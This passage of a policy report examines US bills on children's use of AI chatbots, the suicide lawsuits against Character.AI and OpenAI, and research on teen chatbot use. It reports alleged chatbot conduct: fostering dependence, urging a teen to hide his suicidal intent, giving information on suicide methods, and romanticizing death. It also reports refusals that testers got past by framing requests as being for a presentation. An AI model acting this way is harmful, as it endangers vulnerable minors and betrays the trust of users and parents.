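The mismatch between the study's two deadlines looks like a drafting mistake. If the Act became law on January 1, 2027, the foundation would have to report its findings by January 1, 2028, a year before its deadline for conducting the study. The findings would also be due on the day the Act took effect, too early to include any experience with the required family accounts. Congress could fix the mismatch by setting the report's deadline after the study's.

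The Government Accountability Office would report two years after the Act took effect, or January 1, 2030 in this example. It would examine the use and effectiveness of family accounts and how well companies comply. It would have to consult parents, companies, researchers and child safety advocates, among others, but the list does not include children or teens.

The office must also analyze how many inputs or how much time it takes for a chatbot to drift, and recommend settings for the memory limit. By then, parents would have been choosing among the companies' memory tiers for two years.

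## What the Senate committee changed and where the bill stands

On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the CHATBOT Act and sent it to the full Senate. The new version would require companies to respond when a minor is suicidal and to try to keep obscene material out of minors' chats. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill as of early December.

### The committee vote

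The Senate Commerce Committee adopted a substitute from Cruz, Schatz and Curtis, along with two amendments from Senator Andy Kim, and approved the bill by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted. The committee described the support as unanimous, and *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (Casper, 2026) reported that no objection was recorded, though some members may have had doubts.

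In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz described family accounts, parental consent and protective default settings, all of which were in the April text. He did not mention any change to the definitions or to the preemption of state law. The April text overrides state laws only where they conflict with the Act, and it lets states give children greater protection.

The definitions may still have changed. CCIA described a revision that removed the primary function test. If the substitute kept that revision, the Act would probably cover chatbots built into social networks.

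The committee listed Kim's amendments only by number. He and Husted had introduced the CHAT Act 2.0 a week earlier. That bill would bar companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm or impersonating licensed professionals (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children*, 2026). Kim may have wanted to add some of its ideas to Cruz's bill.

### The new duties on suicide and obscene material

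The April text had no rules on suicide or obscene material. According to Cruz, the amended bill would require companies to:

- make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from presenting obscene material to minors or "facilitating suicidal ideation";
- refer suicidal minors to crisis resources;
- notify the parent of a suicidal minor who has a family account.

The Office of Senator John Curtis described the rules on obscene material and suicide as prohibitions, which would be stricter than requiring reasonable efforts. A single bad reply could violate a prohibition, but under a reasonable efforts standard, a company could defend itself if it had tested its chatbot and fixed the failures it knew about. The committee's announcement also refers to reasonable efforts, so that is probably the bill's standard. It is more workable because no company can guarantee everything its chatbot will write,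 but the FTC would have to decide how much testing is enough.

The senators' descriptions of the suicide rule also differ in scope. Cruz's phrase covers suicidal thoughts, while the committee's announcement and Curtis's office refer to materially assisting suicide. If a chatbot agreed with a girl that nobody would miss her, it might worsen her suicidal thoughts without giving her practical help, so the narrower wording might not cover the reply.

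The rule on obscene material may also cover less than parents expect. In US law, obscenity is a narrow category of sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect. A chatbot could play a teenager's romantic partner and write some sexual scenes without producing anything legally obscene.

According to Cruz, companies would have to send a notice about suicide only to parents with family accounts. If a mother had agreed to an ordinary account for her 15-year-old son, the company would have to refer him to crisis resources but would not have to contact her, even though it would probably already have her contact details from the consent process. Curtis's office described the duty without limiting it to family accounts.

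### The SAFE KIDS Act

The new duties come from the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), a bill by Curtis and Schiff. Curtis announced it on June 23, six weeks before the committee vote, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* is much stricter than the CHATBOT Act. It would require companies to estimate users' ages and treat every user as a minor unless they had established that the user was an adult. Companies would have to assess a chatbot's risks before offering it to minors, and again every year. They could not knowingly or recklessly offer minors a chatbot that claimed to be conscious, promoted isolation from friends and family, or discouraged breaks.

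Curtis's office did not list any of those requirements among the provisions that went into the CHATBOT Act, but it did list regular reminders that the chatbot is artificial intelligence. The SAFE KIDS Act would require a reminder at least every 30 minutes, while the April text of the CHATBOT Act lets parents with family accounts choose the interval.

The SAFE KIDS Act also has more detailed rules on contacting parents. A company would have to notify a parent if the minor was at imminent risk of suicide, or if using the chatbot had caused or would cause certain other serious harms. It could withhold the notice if there was a reasonable basis, as determined by the FTC, to believe that telling the parent was not in the minor's best interest. That exception could protect, for example, a boy who is suicidal because his father beats him. The company would also have to tell minors in advance that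 their parents might be notified.

Neither Cruz nor Curtis's office mentioned the exception or the advance warning when describing the CHATBOT Act. Curtis's office said the duty would apply if a minor "asks about committing suicide", which seems broader than imminent risk. Read literally, that phrase might include a question for a school essay.

### The Youth AI Privacy Act

The committee also approved Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) on August 5. Markey's bill would fix by law many settings that the CHATBOT Act leaves to parents.

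The substitute that Markey offered, published by the U.S. Senate, would bar companies from advertising to users they know to be minors or building profiles of their personalities. Companies could train AI on these users' data only to find and address risks to users. The bill would ban badges, push notifications and unprompted messages for minors. It would also ban typing bubbles, the moving dots that suggest someone is writing a reply.

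Markey's substitute would have let parents sue companies. The committee removed that right, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which still supports the bill.

The bill would bar a chatbot from using personal data from a minor's earlier sessions to write its replies. A session starts with the minor's first message and ends 12 hours after the latest one, or three days after it started, whichever comes first. Markey's substitute would let a parent extend these periods up to a total of 30 days.

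### The dispute over 30 days

Cruz proposed an amendment to remove the 30-day maximum. According to LaCasse in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*, he supported a default period but thought parents should be able to choose a longer one or opt out of automatic deletion. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that Cruz argued longer memory could help with activities such as learning a language.

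Markey replied that long, highly personalized interactions could deepen a child's attachment to a chatbot and weaken the chatbot's safeguards. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also thought unlimited memory was risky for children.

The committee probably removed the cap, but news reports disagree. LaCasse reported that Cruz's amendment passed 15–13 along party lines, while Casper reported that the committee kept the cap. The committee lists Cruz's amendment, "as modified", among those it adopted, which supports LaCasse's account, although the modification may have changed what Cruz first proposed. Casper also described 30 days as the default, but in Markey's substitute it was the longest period a parent could choose.

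Cruz's language example is a fairly weak argument against a cap, because a girl learning Spanish could take a minute at the start of each session to tell the chatbot her level. But a 30-day cap would do little about safeguards that weaken in long conversations. Moore and colleagues measured that effect at 350 earlier messages, which a heavy user could reach within three days. Markey's point about attachment is a better reason for the cap, because a chatbot that remembers a year of a child's secrets may be harder to give up.

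### How the two bills would fit together

Both bills apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, and they use the same knowledge standard. Neither expressly requires age verification. The table compares the April text of the CHATBOT Act with Markey's substitute, before the committee amended it.

| Subject | CHATBOT Act | Youth AI Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Family account for children; parent's consent for teens | No consent required |
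| Chatbot memory | Parent sets the limit in a family account | Up to three days by default; a parent can extend it to 30 |
| Badges, notifications and unprompted messages | Off by default; a parent with a family account can turn them on | Banned |
| Advertising | Targeted advertising banned, with exceptions | All advertising banned |
| Teens who use a chatbot without an account | No protection | Same protection as other minors |
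| Parent's access to chats | Full record in a family account | None required |

If both became law, a company could usually comply by following the stricter rule. For example, a parent might have a switch for push notifications, but the company could not send them to a minor even if the parent turned them on.

Markey's bill would also fill some gaps in Cruz's. Its advertising ban has no exception for ads that respond to a minor's latest message, and its memory limit would cover ordinary teen accounts.

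The record of conversations that the CHATBOT Act requires is harder to reconcile with Markey's substitute, which would allow a company to process what a minor types only to write replies or to find and address risks to users. The substitute defines processing broadly enough to include organizing and analyzing data. A notice about a suicidal child would fit the exception for addressing risks, but a full record that includes homework questions might not. Congress could solve this by adding an exception for family accounts to Markey's bill.

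### The House's KIDS Act

The House had already passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267–117 in late June, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Joe Mullin, writing on Techdirt before the vote, described the package as a revised version of the Kids Online Safety Act combined with other internet bills, studies and reporting requirements. House negotiators had changed it to address Democrats' concerns about privacy and state laws, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026).

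The main dispute with the Senate is over a "duty of care" for social media companies. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to take reasonable measures to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation, but the House left that duty out. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who leads the Senate version, called the House's version "toothless" and told the committee that the Senate would not accept it. Her co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, had called the House version "dead in the Senate" a week before the House vote, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

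These objections could delay the CHATBOT Act if Senate leaders put it in the same package as the Kids Online Safety Act, even though the objections are not about family accounts or parental consent for chatbots.

### The bill's prospects

After the committee vote, Cruz said he would seek passage on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House. *Kids Online Safety Act advances in US Senate with duty-of-care provision* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that senators also hoped to build a broader package on children's online safety. In late August, the bill tracker Modern Action still listed the committee's approval as the latest action on the CHATBOT Act.

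The Senate could pass the bill as a standalone measure by unanimous consent if no senator objected. Combining it with other bills might attract more support, but the package's sponsors would first have to settle the duty of care dispute with the House. Congressional leaders could also attach the bill to must-pass legislation, such as a spending bill.

In early December, lawmakers had less than a month left to act before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The House has never voted on the text the committee adopted in August, because it passed the KIDS Act more than a month earlier.

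If the bill lapses at the end of this Congress, so does the committee's approval. The sponsors could introduce the August text instead of the April version in the next Congress, but the new bill would get a new number and normally need another committee vote.

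## The lawsuits and studies behind the bill

Many of the reports of self-harm that Schatz cited in support of the bill come from lawsuits by parents whose children died by suicide. The best-known cases concern Sewell Setzer III, Juliana Peralta and Adam Raine. Character.AI agreed to settle the Setzer and Peralta cases in January 2026, and the Raine family's case against OpenAI is still pending, so no court has decided whether a chatbot caused any of the three deaths. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 for help.)

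### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app for talking to companion chatbots, most of them created by other users. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, former Google employees, founded the company in 2021. They returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

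Sewell, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court that October. She alleged that he died as a result of long, deeply intimate conversations with the app's characters. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress and violation of Florida's law on deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

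The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. They argued that the chatbot was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected its output.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and declined to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for those about ideas or expressions within it, according to *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. On that reasoning, a family could sue more easily over a missing age check than over a character's opinions.

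Google and the two founders also had to stay in the case. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, wrote that she had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers only whether the law would provide a remedy, so the judge did not decide whether the app had harmed Sewell.

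Garcia's case never reached a trial, which might have tested the facts. A court filing on January 7, 2026, showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with all the defendants, who also settled four other families' cases (Duffy, CNN, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreement was "in principle" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The parties did not announce the terms at the time.

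Character.AI announced on October 12, 2026, that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was seeking a buyer through a court-supervised sale. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against a company, so anyone with a newer claim against Character.AI may have to wait. If a buyer keeps the app running, the CHATBOT Act would apply to the new owner.

### Juliana Peralta and Character.AI

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Her parents sued in Colorado federal court in September 2025, naming the same defendants Garcia had named, plus Google's parent company, Alphabet.

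The family alleges that Juliana confided suicidal thoughts to one of the app's characters, and that the app kept the conversation going without directing her to help or alerting her parents. Their lawyer, Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, accused the company of knowingly designing chatbots to imitate human relationships and manipulate vulnerable children. Like Garcia, the parents claimed that the app was a defective product. Character.AI said publicly that it took users' safety very seriously and had put substantial resources into it.

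App store ratings were part of the dispute. When the family sued, CBS News reported that Google and Apple had until recently rated Character.AI as suitable for children aged 12 and up. By then, Google rated it "Teen" and Apple rated it 17+. A parent who checked the rating in 2023 would have had little reason to think the app was meant for older users.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Peralta case, along with others, in January 2026, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The family had sued less than four months earlier, and the case never went to trial.

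### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court that August. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

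The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that within a few months ChatGPT had become Adam's closest confidant and was drawing him away from his family. When he wrote that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT later gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note.

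The complaint blames these replies on how OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It points to a memory that stored personal details, humanlike mannerisms, a tendency to agree with users and encouragement to keep talking. It also alleges that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions twice:

- Before May 2024, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI told it to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation".
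- In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to take extra care in risky situations.

According to the complaint, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. The timing fits the family's theory, but a boy whose depression was getting worse might have written more even under the old instructions. A flat refusal also has dangers, because it leaves a teenager who has just confided in a chatbot without support.

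The Raines make seven legal claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over ChatGPT's design and one over a failure to warn about its dangers. These require the family to prove that a defect caused harm, but not that the company was careless. Two negligence claims concern the same two issues but require proof of carelessness. The other three are unfair business practices, wrongful death, and a "survival action", which lets the parents pursue claims Adam could have brought himself. The Raines want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

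OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but argued that it was "not caused by ChatGPT", Claims Journal (2025) reported. The company's lawyers wrote that:

- ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times;
- he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it;
- he had also told it that he had reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him.

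OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had repeatedly refused to answer many of Adam's questions about self-harm, according to *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, an analysis by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use.

ChatGPT could have referred Adam to a crisis line 100 times and still have written the replies that the complaint quotes. His earlier suicidal thoughts would not automatically defeat the case, because under California law the test is generally whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not whether it was the only cause. A jury would need to consider the referrals and the harmful replies together, across seven months of messages.

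### Where the OpenAI cases stand

California allows one judge to handle similar lawsuits from different counties, and *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the ChatGPT cases to be handled together. The group began with 12 cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Many of the plaintiffs are adults or the families of adults. None of the cases appears to have reached trial.

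A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. If the court agreed, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still try to prove negligence. Conway's ruling in the Garcia case may help them, although a federal trial judge in Florida can't bind a state court in California.

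One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father, Charbel Habib, told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT had convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). The suit, which Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October, alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticized death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he wrote about suicide. If the allegations are true, the failures happened months after OpenAI added parental controls and other safeguards in response to the Raine suit.

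On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. The same week, a mother filed a proposed class action in federal court over children's data.

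The states brought these cases under existing laws, but the CHATBOT Act would give them a more specific rule to enforce. A state that now has to prove that OpenAI misled parents about safety could instead show that the company opened an account without a parent's consent for a user it knew was 14.

In another recent case, a North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini chatbot, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop, led her into a life-threatening obsession and coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. The Act might not apply, because a school's own chatbot may not count as public-facing.

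The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how common such harm is. AEI points out that many law firms now advertise for clients with claims about chatbots and suicide, so lawsuits could increase even if the harm did not. Lawsuits can still reveal evidence that researchers rarely see. The Raine complaint quotes months of private messages and the company's internal rules, and a trial would let both sides question witnesses about them. But a verdict on what probably happened to one boy would not establish how chatbots affect teenagers in general.

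### The 2025 Senate hearing

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 16, 2025, seven months before Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act. Raine told the senators that ChatGPT had gone from helping his son Adam with homework to coaching him in suicide. He said it had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam had. That count is hard to interpret because it could include messages that gave a suicide hotline number.

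A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said her autistic teenage son began to harm himself after using Character.AI. She said the company had tried to force her complaint into private arbitration and limit its liability to $100.

In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) argued that companies deliberately design chatbots to make children emotionally dependent. She listed humanlike mannerisms, constant agreement, encouragement of long conversations, and a memory detailed enough to build a psychiatric profile of a child. The Act has time limits, memory limits and a "not a person" label, which correspond to items on her list, but no setting to make a chatbot less agreeable.

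The parents could describe their children and what they later found on the children's phones, but no one in the room could know how the children would have fared without the chatbots.

### The FTC's inquiry

Five days before the hearing, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect minors. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency can demand such information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

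The FTC asked the companies what they had done to evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions, limit harm to children and teens, and warn users and parents of the risks. It also asked how they approve characters, test for harmful effects before and after release, enforce age limits, and use or share personal information from conversations, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*.

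The FTC does not appear to have published any findings as of early December 2026. Its results could be useful to Congress because the companies hold figures that outside researchers can only estimate. OpenAI, for instance, can count how many users it believes are under 18 and how often they write about suicide.

### How many teens use chatbots

Most American teenagers use chatbots, but far fewer turn to them for comfort. In the fall of 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17, a sample designed to be nationally representative. Its report, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 59%, while 9% used Character.AI.

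In Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), more than half of the same teens said they had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and 16% for casual conversation. Another use was emotional support or advice, reported by 12%, which is equivalent to about 2.5 million American teenagers.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,060 teens nationwide about "AI companions" for its 2025 report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72% had tried one and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had used one for social interaction or relationships, ranging from practicing conversation to romance. The survey described companions as digital friends or characters, but some teens may have counted ordinary chats with ChatGPT, which would explain why these figures are so much higher than Pew's 9% for Character.AI.

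Aura, a company that sells a parental monitoring app, tracked teens' chatbot use, which can reveal behavior they might not admit to in a survey. Among 10,000 users aged 13 to 17, sexual or romantic role-play was the most common use of companion chatbots, at 36.4%, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Make-believe came next at 23.2%, then homework at 13.1% and emotional or mental health support at 11.1%. But these teens' parents had chosen to install a monitoring app, perhaps because they were already worried, and the figures cover only companion chatbots. The figures therefore don't show how common such role-play is among American teenagers overall.

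*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) reports a national survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. Of these, 13% had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and about 93% of those users found the advice helpful. The survey could not measure the quality of the advice, and a chatbot that agrees with everything may seem helpful to an upset 15-year-old. Still, some of these young people might otherwise have asked nobody.

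### Tests with simulated teens

Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist in Boston, posed as three troubled teenagers to test ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), he proposed six bad ideas to each chatbot. The chatbots supported the ideas in 19 of 60 cases, or 32%. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month.

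The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT for its report *Fake Friend* (2025). Its staff posed as 13-year-olds, wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and sent each one repeatedly. They judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. ChatGPT often refused at first but answered when the supposed teen said the information was for a presentation or a friend. The group was looking for failures, so 53% is not an estimate of how often a real 13-year-old gets a harmful reply.

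Both tests used models that companies have since replaced, but the high failure rate in the larger SAFE-Teen study of 2026 suggests that the problem persisted in newer models.

Tests like these are good evidence about what chatbots write. A researcher can send the same message to ten chatbots and compare the replies, which a court cannot do. But because the tester is an adult pretending to be a depressed girl, the tests don't show how often real teens raise ideas like staying in their room for a month, or whether the replies change what teens do.

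### Use and mental health

Studies of whether chatbots make young people unhappy have to account for the possibility that unhappy young people use chatbots more. *AI Technology Panic* (Huang et al., 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Those with more mental health problems in the first survey were more likely to be dependent on AI in the second, but dependence in the first survey did not predict later mental health problems.

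That finding is evidence against the simplest explanation, that chatbots cause the distress. But it doesn't rule out harm from chatbots, because the study measured dependence on AI in general, including for schoolwork, and an average across thousands of pupils could miss serious harm to a few.

Vulnerable teens may also prefer the kind of chatbot that worries the senators. In *"I am here for you"*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two versions of a conversation about an everyday problem. The chatbot talked like a close friend in one version and made clear that it was a machine in the other. About two-thirds of the adolescents preferred the friendly version, and those who did reported more stress and anxiety and weaker relationships with family and friends. The study measured only their preferences after reading a conversation, so it doesn't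 show how months of talking to a chatbot would affect them.

Experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots can give better evidence of cause. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment of this kind with 981 adults. The researchers varied whether ChatGPT used text or voice and whether people discussed personal subjects. The people who used it most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But people chose how much to use it, so this result has the same weakness as a survey. Lonely people may have had more time to chat.

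Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot, a chatbot they had trained to provide therapy, while 104 others were on a waiting list. Their *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* found that symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among the users with depression, much more than in the waiting group. Staff watched the messages and could step in if someone was in danger. ChatGPT and Character.AI do not work that way, so the result is weak evidence about how the chatbots in the lawsuits affect users.

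Neither trial included anyone under 18. Ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers give a suicidal 14-year-old a companion chatbot to see whether he gets worse. Testing the Act's own controls would be much easier. Researchers could ask several hundred families to volunteer, give half of them a limit on chatbot time or memory, and compare the teens' sleep, mood and friendships six months later.

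## The case for parental control and the case for stricter rules

The lawsuits and the parents' testimony persuaded senators of both parties that Congress should act, but they still disagree about who should protect children. The CHATBOT Act relies mainly on parents. Other bills would ban some chatbots for minors, require companies to take reasonable care in design, or let injured users sue.

### Why the sponsors rely on parents

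*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that parents are more likely than Congress to know which limits suit their child. One 14-year-old might spend two hours practicing French with a chatbot, while another spends two hours telling it that nobody likes her, and a single legal limit would be wrong for at least one of them. The paper calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but praises it for letting parents tailor a chatbot to their child.

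Some supporters favor parental control on principle. The Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm wrote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* that parents, "not government or private companies", have the fundamental responsibility for directing their children's upbringing.

The sponsors also argue that parents lack the means to do this. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed that parents have "almost no tools". That was an exaggeration, because OpenAI already offered parental controls, but a company that offers controls voluntarily can also withdraw them. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) makes the same point about social media safeguards.

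If parents approve an ordinary teen account and never open its settings, the locked defaults would still provide some protection.

Minors would also keep access to a useful technology. In the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, the sponsors describe chatbots as an aid to learning, research and creativity. A ban would take those benefits away from children who had never been harmed.

### An unusually wide coalition

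The same announcement lists 23 supporting groups. They include the American Federation of Teachers (a labor union) and Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety. Two conservative groups, the American Principles Project and the America First Policy Institute, are also listed, as are the American Counseling Association and several groups that fight human trafficking.

These groups have different concerns. Concerned Women for America complained that chatbots expose minors to "false gender ideology", a concern the teachers' union probably does not share. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation was worried about chatbots having sexually explicit conversations and encouraging suicide. The bill leaves most decisions to each family, so its supporters do not have to agree on what a child should read.

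The list is less useful for judging how strongly each group feels. The committee's collection of statements includes none from the AFT, and in its statement the Abundance Institute praises a different bill, about government pressure on online platforms.

### The parents who wanted more

Some of the best-known parents in the debate preferred a stricter bill. In the week Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act, Matthew and Maria Raine, Megan Garcia and Mandi Furniss wrote to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees. They objected to proposals that put "most of the burdens on kids and parents", according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). Their letter did not name the CHATBOT Act. More than 400 parents signed the letter, which asked for the GUARD Act, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group.

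Supporters of stricter rules argue that parents cannot supervise a product whose behavior they cannot predict. A parent can change the settings on one account, but the company writes the chatbot's instructions and can change them for every child at once. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) warns that without such a duty, parents would have to anticipate each new way a chatbot might manipulate or endanger their child.

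These critics also don't expect companies to fix the problem voluntarily. Senator Richard Blumenthal told the Judiciary Committee that AI companies could not be trusted "to have a conscience", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. CCDH, the group that tested ChatGPT by posing as 13-year-olds, argues in *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* that companies should have to test chatbots before release, as toy makers test toys.

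### The GUARD Act: a ban on companion chatbots

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act with Blumenthal in October 2025. It would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions, even with a parent's consent.

Hawley's substitute text, published by the U.S. Senate, defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction. The chatbot must also do at least one of these things:

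- persistently suggest affection for the user, or engage in interactions in which the user makes emotional disclosures;
- present a lasting character and hold itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

The law would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Owners could use a government ID, a bank's record of their age, or age information from a phone or app store if that information came from a verified ID. Companies could also choose another commercially reasonable method, but a typed birth date would not be enough. Companies would have to check new users the same way and repeat the checks periodically.

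The criminal provisions cover all chatbots, including general ones like ChatGPT. A company would commit an offense if it offered a chatbot knowing that the chatbot engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct, or that it solicited, induced or coerced them to kill or injure themselves or to commit violence. Reckless disregard of those facts would also be enough. The maximum fine would be $250,000 per offense, with no prison term.

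Roll Call reported that an earlier version would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that merely posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. The narrower wording is fairer to a company that tries to prevent such conversations and occasionally fails. But it also makes the case depend on what the company knew, so thorough testing might produce evidence against it. The recklessness standard reduces that problem, because a company could still be prosecuted for ignoring obvious warning signs.

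Companies that broke the age check or companion rules would face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, almost five times the CHATBOT Act's maximum. The US attorney general could seek those penalties, while state attorneys general could ask a court to stop the violation. Families would get no new right to sue.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 on April 30, 2026. Representatives Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced a House version the same day, according to Foushee's office (*Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill as of early December.

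### The Kids Online Safety Act: a duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would impose one on social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors are likely to use.

The Congressional Research Service explains that these services would have to use reasonable care when creating and introducing design features, to prevent and reduce listed harms including sexual exploitation, eating disorders, suicidal behavior and compulsive use. Depression and anxiety count only if the symptoms are clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive use.

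ChatGPT does not fit easily into any of those types of service, so the duty probably would not apply to it. The duty might apply to a chatbot built into a social network, which the April text of the CHATBOT Act probably does not cover.

Nonnecke wants Congress to write a similar duty for chatbots. She points out that a lawsuit provides a remedy only after a child has been harmed, while a duty of care would require a company to look for dangers in advance. For example, a company planning a character that begs children not to log off would have to consider the risk before releasing it.

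ITIF replies that "harm" is too vague a standard, and that companies that fear lawsuits might block helpful as well as harmful material about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. Nonnecke answers that courts would judge each company by what was reasonable in its situation, so they would expect less of a start-up than of a large company. She adds that safety laws did not destroy the car and toy industries.

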